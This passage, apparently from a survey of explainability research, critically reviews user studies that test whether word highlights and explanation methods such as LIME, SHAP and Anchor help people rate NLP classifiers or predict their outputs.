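Colour mattered most, by a wide margin. Its F statistic, which reflects how clearly a factor affects the answers, was 729, and no other single factor exceeded 4.5. But several other factors were statistically significant. Importance ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Ratings were lower for words in long sentences. They also depended on how a word's shade ranked among those in its sentence, so people were partly comparing words instead of reading each colour on its own.

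Words with strongly positive or negative meanings also got higher ratings than their colour justified. Schuff and colleagues think people were partly answering the easier question of which words they themselves would use to judge the review. The workers' comments support this. One worker, unsure why a full stop would matter, gave it only a 3 "even though the AI coded it as red color".

In the excerpt about teenage boys, raters would probably see "cynical" as more important than "they" even if both had the same shade, because "cynical" is longer and unkind, while "they" is short and expresses no sentiment. "Cynical" was in fact more important in that example, but raters would think so even if it weren't.

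The effect of word length appeared in every follow-up. Schuff and colleagues found it with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and with 60 people who saw scores from integrated gradients, which calculates each word's importance from how the model's output responds as the input changes. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced it on Wikipedia texts, with both random and SHAP scores. The effect of sentiment was significant only in the original experiment, though the fact-checking study did not test for it.

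Display format also affects ratings. When Schuff and colleagues replaced shading with small bar charts, the effect of word length disappeared and importance ratings fell overall, but most of the other distortions remained. Two research groups could therefore get different ratings for identical importance scores if one used bars and the other used shading.

People's beliefs about the task can distort more than their reading of single words. Psychologists use the term belief bias for the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. People reject this valid argument more often than the same argument about cats, which concludes that no cats can fly. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) looked for a similar effect in evaluations of highlighted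 text. Their participants made predictions and choices instead of giving scores, but the choices come close to a rating.

The two models answered questions about short passages by selecting a span of words. One, a normal model, answered about 75 per cent of the questions correctly. The researchers trained the other to select the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared. For example, if asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, it should answer "recorded". In the first experiment, 123 crowdworkers had to predict the model's answer, either with its ten most important words highlighted or without highlights. They saw the model's actual answer after each attempt.

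| Method behind the highlights | Normal model: share of answers predicted | Last-word model: share of answers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 45% | 16% |
| Plain gradients | 79% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 58% |

A researcher who tested only the normal model would conclude that integrated gradients were the better method. With the last-word model, whose behaviour nobody would expect, plain gradients did better by 11 points, a statistically significant difference. Without highlights, people gave the true answer 48 per cent of the time for this model, three times as often as they gave the model's own, even though the feedback could have taught them the rule. (The gains from highlighting are probably too generous, since the highlighted words could include the answer.)

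In the second experiment, 48 workers compared highlights from two models side by side and chose the one they expected to perform better. When choosing between the normal model and the last-word model, they were right 89 per cent of the time with plain gradients and 95 per cent with integrated gradients, a difference that was not significant. González and colleagues then replaced the last-word model with a mediocre one. Accuracy with plain gradients was still 85 per cent, but with integrated gradients it fell to 52 per cent, close to chance.

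In this harder comparison, workers complained of irrelevant words in about half of their comments on integrated gradients, against about 15 per cent of those on plain gradients. The workers may have been right, but González and colleagues point out that integrated gradients might still be the more faithful method. In that case, the words only looked irrelevant because the model used them in a way people didn't expect.

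Belief bias also gets worse under time pressure. Crowdworkers earn more per hour by working faster, so González and colleagues expect them to be especially prone to this bias. Many of the studies described here relied on crowdworkers.

### Agreement and differences between raters

Researchers usually collect several ratings for each explanation and check whether the raters agree. Raw agreement rates can be misleading because raters sometimes agree by chance. In the study by Strout and colleagues, at least two of the first three reliable workers gave the same answer for more than 90 per cent of the reviews. But there were only three possible answers, so three people choosing at random would produce such a majority 78 per cent of the time.

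Majority votes also hide disagreement. Under the rule in *WT5?!*, an explanation that three of five raters accept counts the same as one that all five accept. Agreement scores that correct for chance, such as those Chan and colleagues give for their alignment ratings, are more informative. But Fleiss' kappa, the usual score, can exaggerate disagreement on a Likert scale because it ignores the order of the points. It treats answers of 4 and 5 as disagreeing as much as answers of 1 and 5.

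Some disagreement between raters comes from how they use the scale, not from what they think of the explanations. Suppose a generous rater gives every rationale from method A a 4 and every one from method B a 5, while a harsh rater gives them 2 and 3. If the generous rater scores eight rationales from A and two from B, and the harsh rater scores two from A and eight from B, then A averages 3.6 and B averages 3.4, even though both raters score B one point higher than A.

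The usual remedy is to normalise within raters by subtracting each person's average from their scores. Researchers often also divide by the person's standard deviation, so that people who use the whole scale don't outweigh those who use only the middle. In the example, subtracting the averages (4.2 and 2.8) puts B ahead again, with a mean adjusted score of 0.32 against −0.32. The gap is smaller than the true one because each rater's average partly depends on which method they saw more often.

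Normalising doesn't work if each person rates only one method. Everyone's average becomes zero, which removes the differences between methods as well as those between people. Participants in Silva and colleagues' study each rated only one method. The researchers asked them to fill in the questionnaire once after five practice questions without explanations, and adjusted the later scores for the earlier ones.

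Schuff and colleagues used a statistical model that jointly estimates each person's tendency to give high or low ratings and the effects of colour, word length and other factors. They also included each sentence's position in the session, because importance ratings rose gradually over the 150 sentences. They suggest that people gave cautious ratings at first to leave room for more extreme cases. If quality ratings drift in the same way, a study that shows all of method A's rationales before any of method B's will favour B, and subtracting each rater's average won't correct it.

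## Predicting the label of the text that is highlighted

Asking people to predict a label avoids most of the problems with rating scales, because a generous annotator and a harsh one get the same score for the same answer. In the simplest version of forward simulation, people predict the model's label for the same text that is highlighted. They don't have to learn anything about the model first, so the test is quick and inexpensive. Hase and Bansal object that the explanation can give away the answer.

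### Guessing with the whole input in view

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) asked crowdworkers to read texts with the most relevant words highlighted and guess the classifier's output. The results correlated moderately with automatic measures based on deleting words, and a variety of other factors also affected people's judgements.

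A moderate correlation is about what one would expect. Deleting "awful" from a review lowers a classifier's confidence, and a reader who sees the word highlighted can infer the prediction, so the two tests agree. Deleting "Posting" would probably also have lowered the confidence of the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers, but a reader who saw "Posting" highlighted would not have known whether the classifier had predicted "Atheism" or "Christianity".

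Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, tested whether people could predict the behavior of a model that answered questions about photographs by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. Each of 280 crowdworkers saw a single question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 different photographs. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. The first 50 photographs were practice and the other 50 were the test. During practice, some workers received feedback after each guess on what the model had done.

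| | Will the model be right? | What will the model answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess every time | 58% (always "right") | 31% (its most common answer to that question) |
| Workers without feedback | 63% | 21% |
| Workers with feedback | 76% | 51% |

People learned a good deal about the model from fifty examples with feedback. For instance, they learned that it usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the photograph showed.

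The explanations were either a heat map of the image regions and question words the model had attended to, a second type of heat map calculated from its most confident answer, or a bar chart of its confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves). None of these made a statistically significant difference to workers' performance on either task, whether workers got feedback and saw explanations throughout or only during practice, or got no feedback and saw them only during the test.

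One reason may be that these explanations leak much less than highlighted text does. A heat map centred on an umbrella shows which part of the photograph influenced the model's answer but not which colour the model predicted, whereas a highlighted "awful" shows both the influential word and the predicted label. Workers who predicted exact answers also mostly couldn't use the task-solving shortcut, because the researchers had paired questions and photographs at random, and earlier work had found that about 79 per cent of such pairs make no sense. If there is no umbrella in the photograph, a worker can't predict the model's answer by working out the umbrella's true colour.

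The heat maps did contain some useful information. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict when the model would fail. A network that used the question and the image was right 65 per cent of the time, and one that used the question and the second type of heat map was right 73 per cent of the time. These networks learned from far more than 50 examples, so people might also have learned to read the heat maps with more practice. The researchers were not optimistic, because they had tried the tasks themselves and found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

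### Showing only the highlighted words

People who can read the whole text can ignore the highlights. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) prevented this by showing annotators only the words the model had selected.

Jain and colleagues built their select-predict model, FRESH, in stages. They first trained an ordinary classifier and scored each word's importance to it. They then kept either the highest-scoring words or the single passage with the highest total score, and trained a second classifier on these extracts alone. The extract is faithful in the sense that the second classifier had no other input. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explain how the classifier used the extract, or why the system selected it.

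The human test used 100 movie reviews and 100 reading questions. For the reading questions, annotators judged whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage was true or false. Three crowdworkers predicted the label from each extract, and the majority answer counted. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and how easy the extract was to read from 1 to 5. For comparison, the test also included human-marked rationales, random extracts, and extracts from an earlier select-predict model by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola.

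| Extract shown | Reviews: correct | Reviews: confidence | Reading questions: correct | Reading questions: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-marked | 99% | 3.44 | 87% | 3.50 |
| FRESH, one passage | 92% | 3.31 | 69% | 2.78 |
| FRESH, separate words | 87% | 3.23 | 65% | 2.60 |
| Earlier model, one passage | 88% | 3.39 | 57% | 2.90 |
| Earlier model, separate words | 84% | 2.97 | 66% | 2.45 |
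| Random passage | 84% | 3.18 | 65% | 2.85 |
| Random words | 65% | 2.09 | 58% | 2.56 |

The random extracts are the most useful part of the design. On the film reviews, FRESH's passages score 92 per cent, but random passages score 84. The reviews averaged 728 words and the extracts were about 30 per cent as long, so even a random passage contains more than 200 words of a review. With 100 reviews, a difference of eight could easily be partly luck. FRESH has a much clearer advantage when the extract consists of separate words, with 87 per cent against 65. On the reading questions, its advantage over random extracts is only four points for passages and seven for separate words.

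Majority voting also makes the annotators look more accurate than they were individually. If three people are each right 83 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 92 per cent of the time. Jain and colleagues conclude that people did about as well as the trained classifier, but they compared the majority vote of several people with the predictions of a single classifier.

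A bigger limitation here is that the researchers marked people's answers against the true label rather than the classifier's prediction. They wanted to know, "Can a human predict the correct label given only the rationale?" This is a reasonable test of whether an extract contains enough evidence, but it isn't forward simulation. The distinction matters little on movie reviews, because the best FRESH classifiers scored 0.94 (on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1). On the reading questions the best score was only 0.67, so the classifiers were wrong roughly a third of the time. If people found the true answer for 69 per cent of these questions and their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, they would have matched its answers only about 56 per cent of the time. The real figure may be higher, since a misleading extract could have led both to the same wrong answer.

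There was also no condition in which people read the full text, so the results can't show how much they lost by seeing only part of it.

The confidence ratings are subjective, but they concern the annotator's own guess, not the quality of the explanation. For movie reviews, ranking the seven kinds of extract by confidence gives nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.95. For the reading questions, the correlation is only 0.14. On these questions, annotators were least accurate with the earlier model's passages (57 per cent correct) but second most confident. They also found these passages fairly easy to read, rating them 3.63 out of 5, compared with 2.19 for the same model's separate words. People may have felt surer of their answers because the text read smoothly, whether or not it contained the sentence they needed.

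### A study that asked both questions

Chan and colleagues collected both forward simulations and alignment ratings for 50 random sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of movie review sentences that people have labelled positive or negative. In the first part, five annotators saw each sentence with a rationale highlighted, guessed which label the model had most likely given, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In the second part, five annotators also saw the model's label and rated from 1 to 5 how well the highlights aligned with it. Every method had to highlight the same number of words in a sentence as the gold rationale, so none could do better just by highlighting more.

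The rationales came from four systems as well as from the gold annotations. All four systems had trained on gold rationales, but they choose words differently:

- SGT+P and AA-FP score words with integrated gradients. This is a fixed formula, so training can change only the classifier it is applied to.
- DLM-FP has a second language model that learns which words to pick.
- A2R+P is a select-predict model, so its classifier sees only the selected words.

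AA-FP and DLM-FP are versions of the researchers' own framework, UNIREX. Another condition had no highlights, so it could not meaningfully be rated for alignment.

| Highlights | Simulation accuracy (%) | Confidence (1–4) | Alignment (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 ± 3.35 | 3.02 ± 0.39 | – |
| SGT+P | 80.8 ± 9.73 | 2.34 ± 0.31 | 3.64 ± 0.28 |
| A2R+P | 41.2 ± 4.71 | 2.83 ± 0.28 | 2.97 ± 0.12 |
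| AA-FP | 72.0 ± 7.78 | 2.00 ± 0.31 | 3.26 ± 0.31 |
| DLM-FP | 83.6 ± 5.41 | 2.77 ± 0.28 | 3.96 ± 0.22 |
| Gold | 81.2 ± 3.03 | 2.88 ± 0.30 | 4.00 ± 0.20 |

For each of the four systems, the correct answer is the label that system predicted. The other two rows involve no model, so the correct answer is the true label.

Chan and colleagues don't define the ± figures in this table, but they are probably standard deviations across the five annotators. For instance, one example sentence in the appendix has a score of 4.80 ± 0.45, which is what four ratings of 5 and one of 4 would give. The appendix doesn't show the screens the annotators used, so it is unclear whether they knew that the models could be wrong, or whether the same five people took part in both halves of the study.

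The five types of rationale rank in almost the same order on accuracy and alignment, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Only the top two switch places. DLM-FP beats the gold rationales on accuracy by only six answers out of 250, and trails them on alignment by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale. With five items to rank, two unrelated measures would agree at least this well about one time in 24, so the correlation is suggestive but not strong evidence by itself.

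Accuracy and confidence, by contrast, have a rank correlation of only 0.2. Almost all of the discrepancy comes from A2R+P, whose rationales led to by far the lowest accuracy and the second-highest confidence of the five. The other four types of rationale are in the same order by confidence as by alignment.

### Why people were confidently wrong about A2R+P

A2R+P learned to highlight the words a person would mark, but it often predicted the opposite label. Its rationales overlapped with the gold ones nearly as much as DLM-FP's did, with a token F1 of 71.0 compared with 72.8.

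One of the 50 sentences was "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description". The gold rationale was "bad" and "ridiculous", and A2R+P's was similar, but A2R+P had labelled the sentence positive. An annotator who saw only the highlighted sentence would have been wrongly sure that A2R+P's label was negative. Annotators who saw the label could tell at once that the highlights didn't support it, and all five gave the rationale a 1.

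Alignment follows accuracy here because both depend on whether the sentence and highlights point to the label the model gave. Confidence depends on how clearly they point to any one label, including one the model didn't give, so it doesn't follow accuracy.

It also means that the average alignment rating for A2R+P, 2.97, is misleading, because people seem to have found the rationales either excellent or terrible rather than mediocre. Among the six example sentences in the appendix, A2R+P's rationales averaged at least 4.8 on the three it classified correctly and at most 1.2 on the three it got wrong.

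The size of the effect is harder to explain. A2R+P classified about 81 per cent of the full test set correctly, so people who read the sentences as accurately as the no-highlights group did should have matched its labels about 76 per cent of the time. For agreement to fall to 41 per cent, A2R+P would have had to misclassify about 30 of the 50 sentences, which is far too many to be due to chance. The rule that all rationales must be the same length could be responsible, because changing how many words a select-predict model selects changes its classifier's input and might change its predictions. This is only a guess, and Chan and colleagues do not address the mismatch.

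A2R+P did badly on both human measures because of its predictions, and there is little sign that its rationales were unfaithful. On the full test set, its comprehensiveness was 0.290, close to DLM-FP's 0.319. Its sufficiency was 0, the best possible score, but its design guarantees this because the classifier sees only the rationale. SGT+P had a comprehensiveness of only 0.139, but people predicted its labels twice as often as A2R+P's and rated its rationales higher. A researcher who used either human measure to choose the most faithful method would therefore have ranked these two in the wrong order, at least as judged by comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

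Chan and colleagues take this result as a warning about overlap with gold rationales. It should also make people wary of the two human measures, because a low score on either could mean a bad rationale or a bad model.

### Highlights that made people less accurate

The top and bottom rows of the table can be compared directly because both are scored against the true label. People identified that label 92.0 per cent of the time without highlights and 81.2 per cent of the time with gold highlights. Seeing the words that a human annotator had picked out as the reasons for the correct answer led to 27 fewer correct answers out of 250.

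Chan and colleagues say they expected gold highlights to fall short of 100 per cent because the true label can differ from the label a model predicts. That can't be the reason, because no model made a prediction in this condition and the researchers counted the true label as correct. The explanation also leaves out the more surprising fact that people did better with no highlights.

There are at least two better explanations. Annotators may have read the unhighlighted words less carefully and so missed a "not" or a change of tone. Or, because they were asked what the model had most likely predicted, annotators who believed that models are easily fooled may have looked at the highlighted words and chosen the answer a fooled model would give. The second explanation would suggest that annotators were trying to simulate a model, even though there was none to simulate in this condition. The study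 doesn't distinguish between the two.

The 92.0 per cent figure is not the right baseline for the other rows, because they have different answer keys. The right baseline for DLM-FP would be how often people predict its labels without highlights, which nobody measured. The shortcut formula gives a rough estimate of about 87 per cent, based on DLM-FP's accuracy of 93.8 per cent on the full test set.

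| | Estimated accuracy without highlights | Measured accuracy with highlights | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLM-FP | 87% | 83.6% | −3 points |
| SGT+P | 87% | 80.8% | −6 points |
| AA-FP | 86% | 72.0% | −14 points |

These estimates are rough. The 50 sentences may not be typical of the test set, and the baselines are slightly too low if the same sentences confuse both people and classifiers. A gain of −3 points is well within the margin of error, but −14 probably isn't. None of the systems shows any sign of a positive gain.

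AA-FP's highlights were not much better than random ones at picking out the words a person would choose. AA-FP scored 47.6 out of 100 for overlap with those words, compared with 44.9 for random importance scores and 85.8 for DLM-FP. Annotators could see the full sentence, so they would have scored about 86 per cent if they had ignored AA-FP's highlights. The highlights must have influenced them, because their accuracy was much lower and their confidence fell to 2.00, from 3.02 with no highlights.

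People would have done better here if they had taken the shortcut, so the usual worry about this design, that people will just take it, doesn't describe what happened very well.

The annotators also disagreed a lot. Fleiss' kappa was 0.25 for the guesses, 0.13 for confidence and 0.16 for alignment. Kappa ignores the order of points on a scale, which partly explains the low figures for the two ratings but not the figure for the guesses, which had only two options. Five people who each label sentences correctly 92 per cent of the time, with two possible labels, would have a kappa of about 0.7. If the reported 0.25 covers all the conditions, most of the disagreement must have arisen when people saw highlights.

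Averages over 250 answers can be fairly stable even when individuals disagree this much. But one person's alignment rating of one rationale provides very little information, and studies with only one rater per explanation would be hard to trust.

### Asking whether an explanation helped after the guess

*INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also collected predictions and ratings, but with six types of explanation that users request from a chatbot. The underlying classifiers labeled tweets as offensive or not, answered yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, and identified the purpose of a line of dialogue, such as asking a question or making a request.

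Six people took part, four of whom had co-authored the paper. Each got nine texts and a randomly ordered list of the explanation types. They looked at one explanation at a time and could guess the classifier's label as soon as they felt ready. They then marked each explanation they had used as helpful or unhelpful.

| Explanation | Guesses that matched the model | Marked as helpful |
|---|---|---|
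| Written justification | 94.7% | 68.4% |
| Most important words | 91.4% | 82.9% |
| Most important sentences | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Similar texts from the training data | 88.5% | 61.5% |
| Counterfactual (an edit meant to change the label) | 85.0% | 25.0% |
| Adversarial example (a small edit that fools the model) | 84.0% | 56.0% |

There are several reasons not to rely on the two columns' rank correlation of 0.83 as further evidence that predictions and ratings agree.

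The accuracy figures are not independent, because participants used about four explanations before each guess, and the guess counted towards the score of every explanation they had used. An explanation could score highly because it often appeared alongside a good one. The numbers are also very small. The percentages for counterfactuals are consistent with as few as 20 uses, 17 of them followed by a correct guess, in which case one more mistake would have put counterfactuals last.

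The study also had no condition without explanations. Participants could read the original text, so they might have reached 84 per cent accuracy from that alone. The participants who were authors also knew the system, and may have rated an explanation as helpful because they expected it to be.

Label leakage may explain much of the top score. Feldhus and colleagues had a language model write the justifications in ordinary sentences. In one example, the justification is that a tweet contains several insults about someone's body, which leaves little doubt that the label was "offensive".

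The ratings are more informative when compared with those from an earlier part of the same study, in which ten students explored the chatbot freely and rated its responses. Those students marked lists of important words as helpful only 42 per cent of the time and written justifications 62.5 per cent of the time. The participants who had to guess labels found important words helpful more often (83 per cent) than justifications (68 per cent). The comparison is loose because only two students did both parts, but it fits the idea that people judge an explanation differently when they have to use it. A list of words such as "fat", "ugly" and "liar" is very useful for guessing whether a classifier called a tweet offensive, even though it isn't much to read.

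Feldhus and colleagues also note that some explanations gave people false confidence and led them to predict the wrong label. When participants marked a counterfactual as helpful, they guessed correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for counterfactuals overall. There were too few cases for this gap to be statistically meaningful, but it matches the pattern with A2R+P, where people felt sure and were mistaken.

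### When the highlights have to change someone's mind

A correct guess is the best evidence that the highlights are informative when the text alone would have suggested a different label. Most people would probably read the excerpt about teenage boys as positive, or at least hesitate over it. If the highlights on "cynical", "they" and "teenagers" lead someone to answer "negative", that person has learned something about the classifier from them. Correctly guessing "negative" for a plainly hostile review isn't evidence that the highlights helped.

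An average over all texts mixes these cases. Researchers could report accuracy separately for texts the model got right and texts it got wrong, but a random sample contains too few errors. DLM-FP misclassified about 6 per cent of the test set, so a sample of 50 sentences would include about three errors, and five annotators would give about 15 answers on those. To learn much, researchers would have to deliberately include many more errors.

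Failures are easier to interpret than successes if someone checks what caused them. When people can see the whole sentence and still do worse than they would without highlights, as with AA-FP, the highlights are hindering them. When they do worse than chance, as with A2R+P, the model's predictions are the first thing to check.

Even when people correctly guess the model's label for a misclassified text, this shows only that the highlights conveyed the label. None of the text studies described here asked people to learn from highlighted texts and then predict the model's label for an unhighlighted one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran a comparable test with images, showing explanations only during practice, and the explanations made no detectable difference.

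In Chan and colleagues' study, alignment ratings and guesses had a correlation of 0.9. Both measure how clearly the highlights point to the model's label, so a researcher who only wants to know that could reasonably collect the ratings and skip the guessing. The correlation doesn't show that highly rated rationales help people understand the model, because neither the ratings nor the guesses measured that.

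## Prediction tests in which the explanation cannot give the answer away

People can show that they have learned something about a model by predicting its output on inputs for which they have seen no explanation. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants saw explanations for one set of inputs and predicted the model's output on another. Baer and colleagues kept the explanation on screen during the test but designed it so that it couldn't reveal the label. Participants in both studies also rated the explanations, so we can check whether the explanations people liked were the ones that helped them predict.

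### Four controls and two tests

Hase and Bansal argued that earlier simulation tests hadn't isolated the effect of the explanations, and they built four controls into theirs:

- Participants never had to predict an output while looking at an explanation of it.
- The researchers compared each person's accuracy after seeing explained examples with the same person's accuracy after seeing the same examples unexplained.
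- Half of the test items were model errors, which weakens the task-solving shortcut.
- Participants had to answer every item. If they could skip some, a method that explains a few inputs very well and is no help with the rest would look better than it is.

Thirty-two undergraduates took part, all with at least one course in computer science or statistics. Each worked with one explanation method on one kind of data, and ten came back for a second test with a different method and different data. The researchers dropped three participants, two for low scores on a screening test and one for working implausibly fast. This left 39 tests with 2,166 answers, 1,103 from forward simulation and 1,063 from counterfactual simulation.

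Some participants predicted how a classifier would label movie review excerpts. Others worked with tabular records of individual people, from which a neural network predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Besides LIME and Anchor, the researchers tested three methods they had developed or adapted. Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that change the input until the model classifies it differently. Prototype is itself a classifier, which labels an input by its similarity to stored examples and shows people the closest one. Composite shows the other four explanations together on one screen.

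The forward test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with their true labels and the model's predictions.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, now with explanations, and rated each explanation from 1 to 7.
4. They predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again.

The gain is the accuracy in phase 4 minus the accuracy in phase 2.

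In the counterfactual test, participants also saw each input's true label. They first predicted the model's output for the edited version without explanations. Then they predicted it again while seeing an explanation of the original prediction, and rated that explanation. An algorithm made the edits. For the reviews, it replaced up to five words with words of similar meaning, and half of the edits changed the model's prediction. Some edited reviews are not good English, such as "a teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events".

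Hase and Bansal write that any improvement between the two rounds is due only to the explanations, which seems too strong. Everyone did the round without explanations first, and nobody did both rounds without them, so some of the gain could come from practice. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticise the fixed order for this reason. But practice should affect all five methods about equally, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them.

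### Which explanations helped, and which ones people liked

Before seeing explanations, participants predicted the model's output correctly 62.7 per cent of the time on text and 70.7 per cent on tabular data. The table combines both kinds of test. Gains are in percentage points with 95 per cent margins of error, and ratings are out of 7.

| Method | Text: gain | Text: rating | Tabular: gain | Tabular: rating |
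|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 4.78 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 3.86 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 4.45 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | 4.20 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 3.85 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | 4.61 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 4.47 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | 5.10 |

The only statistically significant gain is LIME's on tabular data, at 11.25 points (p = .014). It deserves some caution because it is one of ten gains in the table. If no method helped and the ten comparisons were independent, the smallest p-value would still be .014 or lower about 13 per cent of the time.

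Composite is the clearest case of a highly rated explanation that didn't help much. It had the second-highest rating on both kinds of data, but its gain on tabular data was close to zero. A possible but untested reason is that raters only need to find one of the four explanations convincing, whereas people predicting the model's output have to work out which of the four to act on.

Across the five methods, the rank correlation between gain and rating is 0.4 on text and 0.3 on tabular data. Most of the disagreement in each case comes from a single method. On text, the four methods other than LIME rank in the same order by gain and by rating. On tabular data, the correlation rises to 0.8 without Composite.

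None of these correlations is strong evidence, though. Across methods, the gains have a standard deviation of 2.3 points on text and 4.2 points on tabular data, while each gain has a standard error of about 5 points. So the methods differ by no more than one would expect by chance if they were all equally helpful. Their order may be mostly random, in which case ratings can't be expected to predict it. All participants saw the same items, though, which makes comparisons between methods somewhat more precise than these standard errors suggest.

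The ratings are noisy too. Only about four people tested each method on each kind of data. LIME's average rating of 4.78 on text has a margin of error of 1.47 points, which is larger than the 0.93-point gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated methods on text.

Averaged over the five methods, explanations raised accuracy by 6.1 points in counterfactual simulation and by 0.2 points in forward simulation, where three of the five methods lowered accuracy. The difference between the two averages could be due to chance. Prototype raised counterfactual accuracy the most, by 9.5 points (p = .032), but lowered forward accuracy by 2.6 points. Hase and Bansal suggest that its explanations may help only when people see them alongside the input.

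### Do people predict better after explanations they rate highly?

Besides comparing average ratings and predictions by method, Hase and Bansal checked whether a person who rated an explanation highly was more likely to get the matching prediction right. They did this only for the second round of the counterfactual test, so the analysis doesn't cover forward simulation.

For text, with 640 pairs of ratings and predictions, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with an estimated change of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. For tabular data, with 515 pairs, the interval was −2.6 to 5.3. When the text analysis was repeated with ratings adjusted for how each person used the scale, a rating one standard deviation above average was associated with a change of between −3.9 and 12.2 points.

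All three intervals include zero, so the researchers found no evidence of a link, though they acknowledge that this doesn't show there is none. If the true figure were near the top of the first interval, an explanation rated two points higher would go with an accuracy about ten points higher, nearly as much as the best gain in the study. Ratings would then be quite useful. The intervals do, however, make it unlikely that higher ratings go with much worse predictions.

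The analysis might also miss a real link because it relates ratings to whether the prediction was correct, not to whether the explanation made it correct. If someone would have predicted the output without the explanation, their correct prediction still counts as a success for the explanation, even if they gave it a low rating.

An explanation can also deserve its high rating but not help people predict the effect of a particular edit. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and Anchor's explanation was that the word "bittersweet" almost guarantees a positive label. That may well be why the classifier chose that label. But Anchor's rule covers only texts that contain "bittersweet", and the edited version, the one about the teary film, doesn't contain it. The edit changed the label to negative. Across all methods, only seven of 13 people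 predicted this after seeing explanations.

LIME did better with "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the classifier labelled positive. The most important positive words were "funny" and "moment", and the notable negative word was "sucks". The edit kept the positive words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", so it was reasonable to expect the same label. Five of the six people who saw LIME or Prototype explanations predicted this correctly, compared with three of six beforehand. The explanation was useful because the edit happened to change a word that LIME had weighted.

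Participants seem to have followed the instruction to rate explanations without regard to whether the model was right. On text, ratings averaged 4.44 for correct predictions and 4.12 for errors. On tabular data, they averaged 5.09 and 4.64. The researchers found neither difference significant, although ratings were higher for correct predictions in both cases.

### The best-liked explanation made predictions worse

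Most people know which words are unkind before they see any explanation, but they have much weaker intuitions about what makes a passage look machine-written. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) adapted the forward test to three detectors that label a passage as human-written or machine-written. The detectors correctly labelled 99, 92 and 74 per cent of the passages in the study's dataset.

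The 36 participants were students with a background in computer science, and 27 of them had never worked with explanation methods. Each saw explanations from one method (LIME, SHAP or Anchor) for one detector, with 12 people for each method and four for each pairing of method and detector. They first studied a set of passages with the detector's decisions and predicted its decisions on 18 others. They then saw explanations for the first set and predicted the same 18 again.

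The researchers matched each explained passage with a test passage for which the explanation method gave a similar explanation, because random passages might have had too little in common for anyone to apply what they had learned. If anything, this matching should have made the explanations more helpful than they would be in practice.

After each explanation, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with three statements: that they understood why the detector made its decision about the document, that they now better understood how the detector worked, and that the information would help them predict its behaviour.

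| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Understand why | Understand how | Will help me predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 3.06 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.57 | 2.48 | 2.51 |

LIME came first on all three statements, but it was the only method after which people predicted the detectors' outputs less accurately. The paper reports a fall of 13.12 per cent relative to the starting accuracy (p = .006), which is 9.7 percentage points, or 21 fewer correct answers out of 216. The changes for SHAP and Anchor were not statistically significant.

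The last column shows whether participants expected the explanations to help them predict the detector, a forecast they could test a few minutes later. On average, LIME users slightly agreed that the explanations would help, and SHAP users slightly disagreed. Both groups were wrong about the direction, though SHAP users only by a little.

LIME users got worse with each of the three detectors, by five, eight and eight answers out of 72. None of these drops is significant by itself, but since all three groups got worse, it is less likely that one odd group produced the overall result. The p-value of .006 is probably too low, because the significance test treats the 216 answers as independent when they came from only 12 people, each of whom may have had a good or bad second round.

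The researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of people's growing familiarity with the texts. They argue that it still compares methods fairly, since everyone had the same opportunity to become familiar. Familiarity would normally improve predictions, so it is unlikely to explain LIME's decline. Tiredness or second-guessing might make predictions worse, but there is no obvious reason why either would affect only LIME users.

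Schoenegger and colleagues did less than Hase and Bansal to prevent participants from predicting the model's decisions by solving the task themselves. They balanced the passages by the detector's decision, so that equal numbers were "human" and "machine", but not by whether the decision was right. For the detector that is right 99 per cent of the time, anyone who can recognise machine-written text can predict nearly all its decisions without knowing how it works. This affects how the accuracy levels should be interpreted, but it doesn't explain why they fell after LIME explanations.

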